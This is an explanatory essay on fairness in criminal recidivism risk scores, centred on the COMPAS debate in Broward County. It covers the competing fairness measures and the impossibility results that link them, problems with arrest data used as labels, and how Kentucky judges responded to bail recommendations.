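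Neither side disputes the basic facts. Black defendants in Broward had higher scores on average and more new arrests. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to a far larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants. Among people with the same rating for general reoffending, Black and white defendants had fairly similar arrest rates. Later work proved that when groups have different base rates, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both sides' measures. The legal scholar Melissa Hamilton (2019) counts the choices of error measure and accuracy measure among the strategies in the debate.

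### The 998 people who should not have been there

Both sides also missed a mistake in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates on which people in the two-year file were scored. The arrest records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The reporters had correctly dropped such people if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the file.

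Removing them cuts the number of reoffenders from 3,251 to 2,253 and the total from 7,214 to 6,216. The two-year rearrest rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effects by race are:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
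| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting the mistake did not change the false positive rate, because the mistake involved only people with a new arrest. It hardly changed the false negative rate, because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the other reoffenders. The main finding of the 2016 story therefore still holds, but COMPAS's higher ratings were wrong more often than either side had thought.

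The correction also weakens a secondary argument on each side. Barenstein's figures imply that COMPAS rated 32% of white defendants higher risk when 30% had a new arrest, so it no longer appears to have rated too few of them that way. They also imply that it rated 57% of Black defendants higher risk when 43% had a new arrest, a larger excess than the reporters claimed. Northpointe had complained that the story ignored overall accuracy, the share of all ratings that turned out right, which was similar for the two races. With the correction, accuracy fell from 64% to 62% for Black defendants and rose from 67% to 69% for white defendants. The gap in positive predictive value also grew, from 4 points to 6.

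### Age, race and a secret formula

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out part of the COMPAS formula. They looked for people with no known criminal history whose current arrest was their first, because such people should have the lowest possible raw score for their age. Under the published formula, these scores would fall at a constant rate as age rose, but the decline slowed with age. For general reoffending, the estimated score fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, 0.033 a year up to about 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

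By this estimate, age alone put Borden's raw score about 1.1 points above Prater's. This difference may explain much of why an 18-year-old with minor offences scored higher than a 41-year-old armed robber. Younger people reoffend more often, but a judge who assumed the score mainly reflected a person's record would misread it.

The bend also matters for the regression in the 2016 story, which used only three age bands and so treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If Black defendants within a band were younger on average, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history. Adding race barely helped, reducing the average size of the errors from 0.521 to 0.506 with one of their methods. They concluded that COMPAS depends at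 most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

This is a strong objection to the 45% figure but not to the unequal error rates. According to Rudin and colleagues, a simple model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by the reporters' measure.

Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of the score. Rudin and colleagues did not have the answers about work, education and drug use, so they could not tell whether those answers mattered more or whether some scores were wrong. They found several people with long records and very low scores for violence. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, scored 1, the lowest score. Another person who scored 1 had a past charge of attempted murder and was later charged with kidnapping and armed sexual battery. Staff might have entered something incorrectly, or the formula might give old offences little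 weight, but outsiders can't check without the formula.

With an error rate of 1% per item, about three quarters of 137-item forms would have at least one mistake and 40% would have two or more. Rudin and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they warn that, with more than 100 questions, even a 1% error rate could put several wrong answers on almost every form. For the 28 or so items that go into one reoffending score, the chance of at least one mistake is about a quarter. That would still affect many people, and a defendant who can't see the calculation will find it hard to show that a mistake changed his score.

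Jackson and Mendoza replied for the company in 2020 that critics were wrong to treat the documented formula as the exact calculation, because the software transforms age before applying the weights. If so, the bend that Rudin and colleagues found is part of the design rather than a fault. But the formula appears in the company's own guide for practitioners, who could easily take it literally too. The reply also confirms that nobody outside the company can reproduce a score from the published description.

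### Untrained people and a two-variable formula

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicts better than ordinary people. They recruited participants online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and criminal record but not race. Participants guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and learned after each guess whether they were right.

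Participants were right 62% of the time on average. Taking the majority answer of about 20 people for each defendant raised accuracy to 67%, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The majority answers also had a racial gap, with false positive rates of 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, although participants were not told the defendants' race. Dressel and Farid then fitted a formula that used only age and number of earlier convictions, and it was right 67% of the time.

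The company's official response said that the two-variable formula might be over-fitted, meaning tuned to quirks of the data used to build it. Dressel and Farid had tested the formula on defendants whom they left out when fitting it, and two variables leave little room for over-fitting. But all the defendants came from Broward, so the test could not show how the formula would perform elsewhere. The company also argued that the similar accuracy reflected well on COMPAS, since pooled judgements often predict well, though a county might still question whether COMPAS was worth its price.

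Lin and three co-authors, including Jennifer Skeem, repeated and extended the experiment in 2020. Under similar conditions, people and algorithms again did about equally well, but the algorithms did better on three other datasets. Their advantage was particularly large when participants did not learn after each guess whether they were right. The algorithms also did better than people when the descriptions included more risk factors.

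Judges work under conditions closer to these later experiments, since they have thick files and usually learn what became of a defendant months later, if at all. The original result is therefore poor evidence that judges can predict as well as an algorithm. It is better evidence that a complicated algorithm may predict no better than a simple one, because the later experiments tested people's predictions and did not show that COMPAS needs its long questionnaire.

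### How one county became a standard test

The reporters put their data online so that others could check their work. The files contained scores, race, age, criminal history and later arrests, which courts and companies rarely publish together. Researchers could test new methods for making algorithms fairer on a real and well-known controversy, and later researchers used the same files so that they could compare results. By 2019 Barenstein considered this perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Some researchers used it to study new questions. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), for example, looked for a disparate impact on Hispanic defendants, whom the original story had largely left out. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai were still using the data in 2026, for a causal analysis.

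Bao and co-authors objected in 2021 to using such data as a general test of fairness methods. Their first complaint was that many papers treat a new arrest as a new crime and ignore errors in the records. Barenstein's discovery supports them, since researchers had used the two-year file for about three years before anyone pointed out that it had 998 people too many.

They also argued that equalising error rates in a dataset is weak evidence of what would happen in court, where judges have discretion over how to use a score. A method that halves the racial gap in false positives in the data could therefore have a much smaller effect on who goes to jail, or none. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their argument, computer scientists who ignore this context risk reinforcing value judgements already built into the data. For example, a researcher who reuses an earlier paper's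 cut-off between scores of 4 and 5 also adopts a decision about who counts as risky.

These objections are strongest against papers that use the Broward data as a convenient test set for an algorithm and then claim to have made criminal justice fairer. They apply much less to studies of COMPAS itself. The county's records are the right evidence for those studies, as long as researchers correct the known errors and don't assume other counties are the same.

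## Fairness measures: why they conflict and which should count

ProPublica and Northpointe drew opposite conclusions from the same Broward County counts because they measured fairness differently. In the definitions below, *Y* is 1 for a person who has the outcome, such as a new arrest, and 0 otherwise. *S* is the person's score, and a threshold divides scores into "high" and "low". P(*A* | *B*) means the share of people with *B* who also have *A*.

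- Demographic parity: P(high | Black) = P(high | white). The same share of each group gets a high rating.
- Error-rate balance: P(high | *Y* = 0, Black) = P(high | *Y* = 0, white), and P(low | *Y* = 1, Black) = P(low | *Y* = 1, white). People who do not reoffend are equally likely to get a high rating in both groups, and people who do reoffend are equally likely to get a low one.
- Predictive parity: P(*Y* = 1 | high, Black) = P(*Y* = 1 | high, white). High ratings come true equally often in both groups.
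- Calibration: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, Black) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, white) = *s*, for every score *s*. Among people with a score of 30%, for example, 30% of each group have the outcome.

COMPAS scores don't state a percentage, so researchers can test only whether the two groups' shares match each other.

Demographic parity has few defenders in this field. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets it aside as hard to justify for predicting reoffending. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) points out that even a perfectly accurate tool would fail this measure if the groups reoffended at different rates.

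A calibrated tool, whose scores mean the same thing in each group, can still fail predictive parity if a risk category covers several scores and the groups are spread differently across them. Suppose a high rating covers scores of 60% and 90%. In one group, 80 people score 60% and 20 score 90%, so (48 + 18) ÷ 100 = 66% of the high ratings are correct. In another group, 20 people score 60% and 80 score 90%, so 84% are correct.

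### How the base rate ties the measures together

Chouldechova showed that one equation links the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the base rate *p*. It follows from counting the people in a group of size *N*:

1. *pN* people reoffend. The tool misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly rates *pN*(1 − FNR) people high.
2. For every correct high rating there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong high ratings.
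3. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 50%, it finds 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 300 are 60% of its high ratings, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 other people, an FPR of 40%. In the group with a base rate of 40%, it finds 240 of the 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 others, an FPR of 26.7%. The FPRs differ even though nobody designed the tool to be harsher on one group. When PPVs are equal and base rates are not, the FPR, the FNR or both must differ between the groups, unless the tool makes no mistakes.

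The Broward counts fit the equation, as any set of counts must:

| | *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) | (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |

The FPR for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and this ratio is the product of three factors. Different base rates contribute a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also gave high ratings to a larger share of Black reoffenders, which contributes 1.38. Its high ratings were right slightly more often for Black defendants, which multiplies the ratio by 0.85. The difference in base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable, but the imbalance did not have to be this large.

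Chouldechova describes three ways to trade the measures off against each other. Applied to Broward, with the figures for white defendants as the target, they would work out like this:

- Equal PPVs and equal FPRs. The tool would have to miss about 68% of Black reoffenders, instead of 28%.
- Equal PPVs and equal FNRs. The FPR for Black defendants would still be 38%.
- Equal FPRs and equal FNRs. High ratings would come true for 70% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants.

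She thinks it may be best, at least in some cases, to equalise both error rates and let the PPVs differ. The drawback is that a high rating would then be stronger evidence against a Black defendant than against a white one. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the two differently.

Her case for caring about error rates is that they can translate directly into punishment. Imagine a court that gives everyone rated low the minimum sentence and everyone rated high the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is

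(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

If a low rating led to a three-month sentence and a high rating to nine months, then at the Broward rates Black defendants who do not reoffend would get 1.3 months more on average than white defendants who do not reoffend. Black defendants' longer records explain only part of the gap in ratings. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. If a high rating brought help instead of a longer sentence, the same gap in ratings would favour Black defendants.

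### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's equation covers ratings with two categories. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They compared average scores instead of error rates, and required that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend do too. A calibrated tool can meet both conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

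The proof is short. If 100 people have a score of 30% and the tool is calibrated, 30 of them reoffend. Adding up all the scores in a group therefore gives the number of reoffenders, and the group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend, and *y* the average score of people who do. Then

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which gives *x* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*).

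If *y* is 70%, *x* must be 30% in a group with a base rate of 50%, and 20% in a group with a base rate of 40%. Two groups with different base rates can share *x* and *y* only if prediction is perfect, with *y* at 100% and *x* at 0. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation and the conflict disappears.

When groups have equal base rates, a tool can meet all the conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. Giving everyone the base rate as a score would always meet them, but it would be useless to a judge because every defendant would get the same score.

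Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. Suppose a tool were calibrated in Broward and gave Black and white reoffenders the same average score *y*. The average scores of Black and white people who did not reoffend would then differ by (1.059 − 0.649) × (1 − *y*), where 1.059 and 0.649 are the two groups' odds of reoffending. To keep that difference below 2 percentage points, *y* would have to be above 95%, which is far higher than any recidivism tool achieves.

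The result holds for any way of assigning risk, including a judge's private estimates, so abolishing the software would not remove the conflict. Psychologists had already encountered this conflict in job testing. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) cites a 1976 article in which Hunter and Schmidt found that roughly the same two definitions "almost invariably conflict".

Relaxing one of the conditions enough can remove the conflict. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning, which is compatible with error-rate balance even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. But people wanted calibration so that a score would mean the same thing in each group, and a score that meets only a weaker condition may not.

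### Equal treatment with unequal error rates

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination, because a group's error rate depends on how risk is spread across the whole group, including people far from the decision threshold. In their view, fairness depends mostly on whether the same threshold applies to everyone.

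In an invented example, a court knows each defendant's exact risk and detains everyone above 50%:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with 60% risk, all detained | 100 | 100 |
| Defendants with 20% risk, all released | 100 | 100 |
| Defendants with 10% risk, all released | 0 | 200 |
| People who would not reoffend | 120 | 300 |
| Of these, detained | 40 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 13% |

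The court treats people with the same risk the same way, yet the false positive rate is two and a half times as high in Group 1 as in Group 2. Group 2 might differ only because police have started arresting its members for minor drug offences. These arrests would harm Group 2 but make its false positive rate look better.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also worked out what equal false positive rates would require in Broward. They estimated each defendant's risk of a new arrest for violence; 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had such an arrest. They supposed that society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining anyone with a risk of at least 25%. Given that trade-off, the best way to equalise the rates was to raise the threshold to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text swaps these two thresholds,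 as its own explanation shows.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would then be jailed while a Black defendant with a 30% risk went free. They argue that the extra crimes would mostly harm Black communities, because most violence happens between people who know each other.

Making a tool less accurate can also equalize false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave them all the average score. This lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants until it matched the rate for white defendants, but it also lowered the AUC for Black defendants from 0.76 to 0.57, not much better than guessing. Many of the Black defendants still above the threshold were there by chance, not because they posed the greatest risk.

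This is a convincing argument against treating equal error rates as a goal in themselves. It is a weaker defence of any particular tool, because it assumes that the risk estimates are right. The spread of those estimates also depends on what the builders chose to measure. If they collected less useful data about one group, the estimates for that group would bunch around the average and its error rates would change. That doesn't seem to have happened in Broward, where the AUC was about the same for both races, but it could happen elsewhere.

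Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold isn't always fair. If detention harmed Black defendants more than white defendants, for example, a higher threshold for Black defendants might be justified.

### Calibrated but discriminatory

Calibration also has a serious weakness, because a tool can pass it while ignoring information that would help many defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people from certain neighbourhoods even if they have good credit.

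For example, a court might serve two neighbourhoods with 100 defendants each. In East, 80 defendants are Black and 20 are white. In West, 20 are Black and 80 are white. East's defendants can be divided by criminal record into 50 with a 70% risk and 50 with a 30% risk. In West, 25 have a 70% risk and 75 have a 10% risk. Within each neighbourhood, Black and white defendants have the same mix of risks.

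A court that detains everyone who scores above 40% could use a tool based on criminal records or one based only on neighbourhood. The neighbourhood tool gives everyone in East a score of 50% and everyone in West 25%.

| | Tool using records | Tool using neighbourhood only |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants detained, out of 100 | 45 | 80 |
| White defendants detained, out of 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Detained people who would have reoffended | 52.5 | 50 |

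Both tools are calibrated by race. In East, half of Black defendants and half of white defendants reoffend, which matches the neighbourhood score. But using the neighbourhood tool puts 25 more people in jail than using the other one and prevents slightly less crime. The extra people in jail are all Black or white defendants from East with a 30% risk, while 25 people in West with a 70% risk go free. A builder might leave out criminal records on purpose or never think to ask for them.

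A builder can also discriminate through risk categories. If a tool reports only "low", "medium" and "high", its builder can set different boundaries for each group and still make each category's reoffending rate match across groups. The tool will then rate some members of one group high and equally risky members of the other medium.

Calibration by race also doesn't guarantee calibration for any other group. COMPAS was close to calibrated for Black and white defendants in Broward, but women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Each defendant belongs to several groups at once, including a race, a sex, an age group and a neighbourhood, and only a perfect tool could be calibrated for all such groups. Someone therefore has to decide which groups matter, and that decision can't be made mathematically.

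COMPAS roughly passed a calibration test, but that result does not show whether better inputs would have separated low-risk Black defendants from high-risk ones. Finding out requires building an alternative tool and comparing it with COMPAS.

### Long against equal error rates

The philosopher Long defends calibration and rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He imagines a teacher who grades papers from two discussion sections and gives only As and Bs. In each section, 80% of the papers that get a B deserve it.

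| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers given a B | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate (wrong Bs among A papers) | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, where the teacher would have graded his paper the same way and a B would have had the same 20% chance of being wrong. Long argues that Filbert can complain about the mistake, but not that he was treated unfairly because of his group, since being in the other group would not have helped him.

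Long supports this with a case in which the teacher is harsher on Section 1 and gives 12 Bs there, 75% of them correct. The false positive rate in Section 1 rises to 15%, still far below Section 2's 40%. Someone who judged fairness by that rate would wrongly conclude that the teacher was harsher on Section 2.

He also objects to what equal rates would require. Suppose a county gave cash to defendants with a high risk of rearrest, to help them stay out of trouble. The false positive rate would again be higher for Black defendants, because among defendants who would not be rearrested, a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants would get the money. Equalising the rates would mean setting a higher risk threshold for Black defendants and giving the money to fewer of them.

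The grading example doesn't explain why A papers wrongly received Bs more often in Section 2. The teacher uses one rubric and ignores the section, so the A papers in Section 2 must have looked more like B papers than those in Section 1 did. Something similar happens in court. In New York, Arnold and colleagues found that Black defendants were more likely to have earlier felony convictions than equally risky white defendants. If heavier policing caused that difference, a Black defendant with a long record does have a reason to wish he had belonged to the other group, because his record would have been shorter.

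Long agrees that if police arrest Black reoffenders more readily, a score based on arrests is miscalibrated as a measure of reoffending, and he wants that corrected. He also accepts that many wrongful detentions in one community may do more harm than the same number spread out, which could justify a higher threshold there. But he argues that these are reasons to fix the data or move the threshold, and that equalising false positive rates would correct these problems only by luck.

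### Hellman's case for error rates as a warning sign

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman comes closest to ProPublica's side. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness is about how to treat people. She therefore considers predictive parity the wrong kind of measure and looks instead at the balance between false positives and false negatives.

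Her example is a medical test given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues, which she then reuses as a parole tool:

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk and would reoffend | 60 | 16 |
| Rated high risk and would not | 20 | 5 |
| Rated low risk and would reoffend | 6 | 22 |
| Rated low risk and would not | 14 | 57 |

Of the people the tool rates high-risk, 75% of Greens and 76% of Blues would reoffend. But it wrongly flags 59% of the Greens who would not reoffend and misses 9% of those who would. For Blues, those rates are 8% and 58%. The tool's mistakes usually keep Greens in prison but let Blues out.

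Hellman treats such an imbalance as a sign that the data may be biased or that the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice, but she doesn't claim that it is unfair in itself. In Broward, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so by her standard COMPAS needed investigating.

The ratio produces many false alarms when used as a warning sign. In the earlier example of a court that knows everyone's exact risk, the false negative rate is 25% for Group 1 and 40% for Group 2. The ratios are 1.33 and 0.33, a fourfold difference, even though the court uses the same threshold for everyone. The warning would be more useful if researchers first calculated how much of the imbalance would arise under equal treatment because the groups' risks differ, and then tried to explain the rest. They could still ask whether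 injustice had caused the risks to differ.

Her division between belief and action is also less sharp than it seems, because judges act on what they believe. Poor calibration can therefore lead directly to unfair treatment. Long gives the example of a score of 8 that means an 80% risk for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants. A judge who doesn't know this and detains everyone with an 8 holds Black defendants to a stricter standard.

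### Hedden's coins

Hedden looks for a prediction that is obviously fair and then checks which measures it fails. He imagines 40 people who each receive a weighted coin at random and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The best way to predict whose coin will land heads is to use the label as the person's score and predict heads if it is above 50%.

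| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 75%, 8 labelled 12.5% | 10 labelled 60%, 10 labelled 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people who got tails | 31% | 48% |

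The method ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do better. Yet it satisfies only one of the eleven measures Hedden considers, calibration. It fails the other ten, including demographic parity, predictive parity and error-rate balance, because Room A's coins are easier to predict. The conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved can't explain these failures, since the base rates are equal.

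Hedden concludes that none of the ten measures is necessary for fairness, and one counterexample is enough to support that conclusion. He also believes calibration probably is necessary. The coin example is consistent with this belief but doesn't establish it. His separate reason is that without calibration, the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's group.

According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one paper argues that the coin case does not carry over to most automated decision systems in use, and that some of the rejected measures might still be necessary for those systems. Hedden says the case is unrealistic, since the rooms have no history of oppression and a person's room doesn't affect which coin they get. Race does affect people's arrest records, jobs and neighbourhoods.

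The coins also differ from court scores because their labels give the exact chance of heads, so nobody could build a better predictor. A court's score is an estimate based on whichever inputs the builders chose. The East and West example had two calibrated tools, one much fairer than the other, but the coin case offers no such choice. The coin case shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness, but not that COMPAS's did.

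The book chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that nobody thinks a hiring process must be unfairly biased just because it isn't calibrated, and that algorithms should not face a different standard. It therefore leaves room for adjusting scores to make false positive rates less unequal. The comparison with hiring is less persuasive for risk scores that state a percentage, since a judge will reasonably assume that a score of 30% means a 30% risk for everyone.

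Hellman and Hedden disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hellman accepts that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, and Hedden accepts that they may be evidence of unfairness. The best-supported position seems to be that calibration is a minimum requirement for scores that officials read as probabilities, as long as the harm of a mistake is similar for each group. Evaluators should then check whether the tool ignores useful information, and investigate any gap in error rates that different base rates don't explain.

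### Unequal predictions in an unequal world

According to Hellman's summary, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argued in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that past and present racial inequality in crime and arrests makes any prediction of criminal risk from existing information unequal too. Hedden quotes her conclusion that "Race neutrality is not attainable".

The proof of the impossibility theorem supports her. A calibrated tool's average score for a group equals the group's base rate. If 51% of one group and 39% of another are arrested again, any calibrated tool's average scores for the two groups will differ by 12 percentage points. An equally accurate judge's estimates would differ by the same amount on average. A difference in arrests could come from poverty, discrimination, unequal policing or a combination of these, and a tool that predicts arrests would reproduce it whatever the cause.

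Hedden concludes that the best response may sometimes be to change something other than the algorithm. His analogy is a congestion charge, which costs poor commuters a larger share of their income. The city could write complicated exemptions, but it might do better to keep the simple charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes. In criminal justice, that could mean leaving the score alone and changing the threshold, the consequences of a high score or the conditions that lead to arrest.

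Mayson explains why some inequality in scores is unavoidable, but a tool can also add to existing inequality. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used causal methods to separate bias in the COMPAS dataset from bias added by a model, and concluded that common models such as logistic regression made the racial bias in the data worse. If they are right, a gap in the scores can't be excused as only a reflection of society. They also concluded that race itself causes higher COMPAS scores, which is hard to reconcile with Rudin and colleagues' finding that the scores depend at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. How much bias COMPAS adds is therefore still uncertain, but builders can check whether a tool adds bias by comparing its scores with the outcomes it was trained on.

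### Opposite verdicts on the same models

A single model can look biased in opposite directions, depending on the measure. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four common types of model on data from the US National Institute of Justice. The paper reports 250,000 records, but the counts in its tables add up to about 25,750. The models were right 66% to 74% of the time.

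Joshi calls not reoffending the "positive" outcome, which swaps the usual names of the error rates. With the usual names, the main results were:

| Comparison | Result across the four models | Group disadvantaged, according to Joshi |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to reoffend | 2.3 to 6.4 points higher for Black people | Black people |
| False positive rate | 4.2 to 8.8 points higher for Black people | Black people |
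| False negative rate | 1.8 to 2.9 points higher for white people in three models, 0.1 points lower in one | Black people in three models, white people in one |
| Reoffending among people predicted not to reoffend | 1.2 to 5.0 points higher for Black people | White people |
| Prediction when only the recorded race changes | More favourable as Black in two models, no significant difference in two | White people in two models |

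Three of the models also failed a test of calibration by race. The fourth, which used gradient boosting and was the most accurate, passed.

The verdict in the row on people predicted not to reoffend depends heavily on interpretation. White people given this prediction reoffended less often than Black people given it. Joshi counts this as unfair to white people, because it suggests that they had to be safer to get the same prediction. But the same models wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people, which Joshi counts as unfair to Black people. Both patterns can be expected when the group with more recorded reoffending also has higher scores.

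Joshi's significance tests make the smaller gaps look more certain than they are. For example, predictions were 0.7 to 1.6 points more accurate for white people, and Joshi reports all these gaps as significant. With about 11,000 white and 15,000 Black people, a gap of 0.7 points is only slightly larger than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The gaps in false positive rates are too large for this problem to affect them.

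Joshi asks for stricter definitions so that fairness measures stop giving different answers, but the measures already have exact definitions and still conflict. Researchers can, however, state in advance which measure they will use and why it suits the decision, rather than choosing one after seeing the results.

### What faulty labels do to every measure

All these measures except demographic parity depend on knowing who reoffended. Researchers usually know only who was arrested, so label bias can make a fair tool look unfair or an unfair one look fair.

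In the earlier example of two invented districts, Northside and Southside, 400 of every 1,000 people released reoffend, but police catch 60% of the reoffenders in Northside and 40% in Southside. Suppose a tool works equally well in both districts, giving a high rating to 300 of the 400 reoffenders and to 150 of the 600 others. Suppose also that, within each district, police are equally likely to catch reoffenders with high and low ratings.

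| | True outcome, both districts | Arrest records, Northside | Arrest records, Southside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 36% | 39% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 40% | 27% |

In the arrest records, the tool appears to overrate people in Southside. A smaller share of people with high ratings there are later arrested, and the false positive rate is higher. A builder who trusted the records might equalize the positive predictive values by giving more high ratings in Northside or fewer in Southside. Either change would make an even-handed tool harsher on Northside, the more heavily policed district. The false negative rate is accurate only because the example assumes that police watch people with high ratings no more closely than others in the same district.

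Much information is missing. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Clearing a crime means identifying a suspect and, usually, making an arrest.

Courts have known for decades that arrest figures can reflect how police treat different groups. Hellman recalls *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law with figures showing that police arrested more young men than young women for drunk driving. Justice William Brennan doubted the figures, because police might arrest young men for drunk driving while young women who did the same were "chivalrously escorted home".

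Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute the claim that fairness makes predictions less accurate and so reduces public safety. They argue that if arrests are a biased measure of crime, a model that predicts arrests less accurately may predict crime better. That is possible, but biased arrest data weakens both sides of the argument, because the false positive rates that critics use to show that COMPAS is unfair come from the same arrest records as the accuracy figures that its defenders rely on.

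## What judges do with risk scores

Fairness measures describe a tool's ratings, but the judge who reads them decides what happens to the defendant. A score's effect on racial gaps therefore depends on which judges follow it, when they overrule it, and what they would have decided without it.

Suppose two judges each release 30% of defendants without money bail, whatever their race. One works in a rural county with 900 white and 100 Black defendants, the other in a city with 100 white and 400 Black defendants. A tool then rates all of these defendants low risk, so the state recommends releasing them. The rural judge raises the release rate to 50%, but the city judge raises it only to 35%. Statewide, the rate is now 48.5% for white defendants ((450 + 35) ÷ 1,000) and 38% for Black defendants ((50 + 140) ÷ 500). This is a gap of 10.5 percentage points, although each judge still releases Black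 and white defendants at the same rate.

A tool's effect on the racial gap in release rates also depends on what those rates were before judges used it. If both judges had been releasing 40% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants, and the recommendation had led them to release 45% of each group, the same tool would have closed a 20-point gap.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Something like the first example seems to have happened in Kentucky, which has scored arrested people since 1976. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the result when setting bail. The tool used then had 12 yes-or-no questions, listed with their points in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). Another pending case added 7 points, for example, and an earlier felony conviction added 1. Judges heard only whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

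The law also recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up about 90% of cases. Before the law, judges had released only 32% of such defendants without money bail.

Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, compared the trend in judges' decisions before the law with their decisions afterwards. Releases rose slightly, but only briefly, because judges returned to their old habits. Judges who saw mostly white defendants had become more lenient than other judges, which affected the statewide racial gap. When Stevenson accounted for each court's own trend, the change in racial disparities disappeared. In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of other events in the same period can look like effects of the law, but this doesn't explain why courts under the same law responded so differently.

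Large local differences persisted for years. In 2018, courts in Boyd County released 17% of defendants without financial conditions, while those in neighbouring Lawrence County released 65%, according to *Justice on a Budget*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal. Some of that difference could come from the counties' different mixes of cases.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Judges could already see the risk level before the June 2011 law. High-risk cases never got a recommendation, so they served as a comparison group. After the law, the rate at which judges required no money bail rose 10 to 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones.

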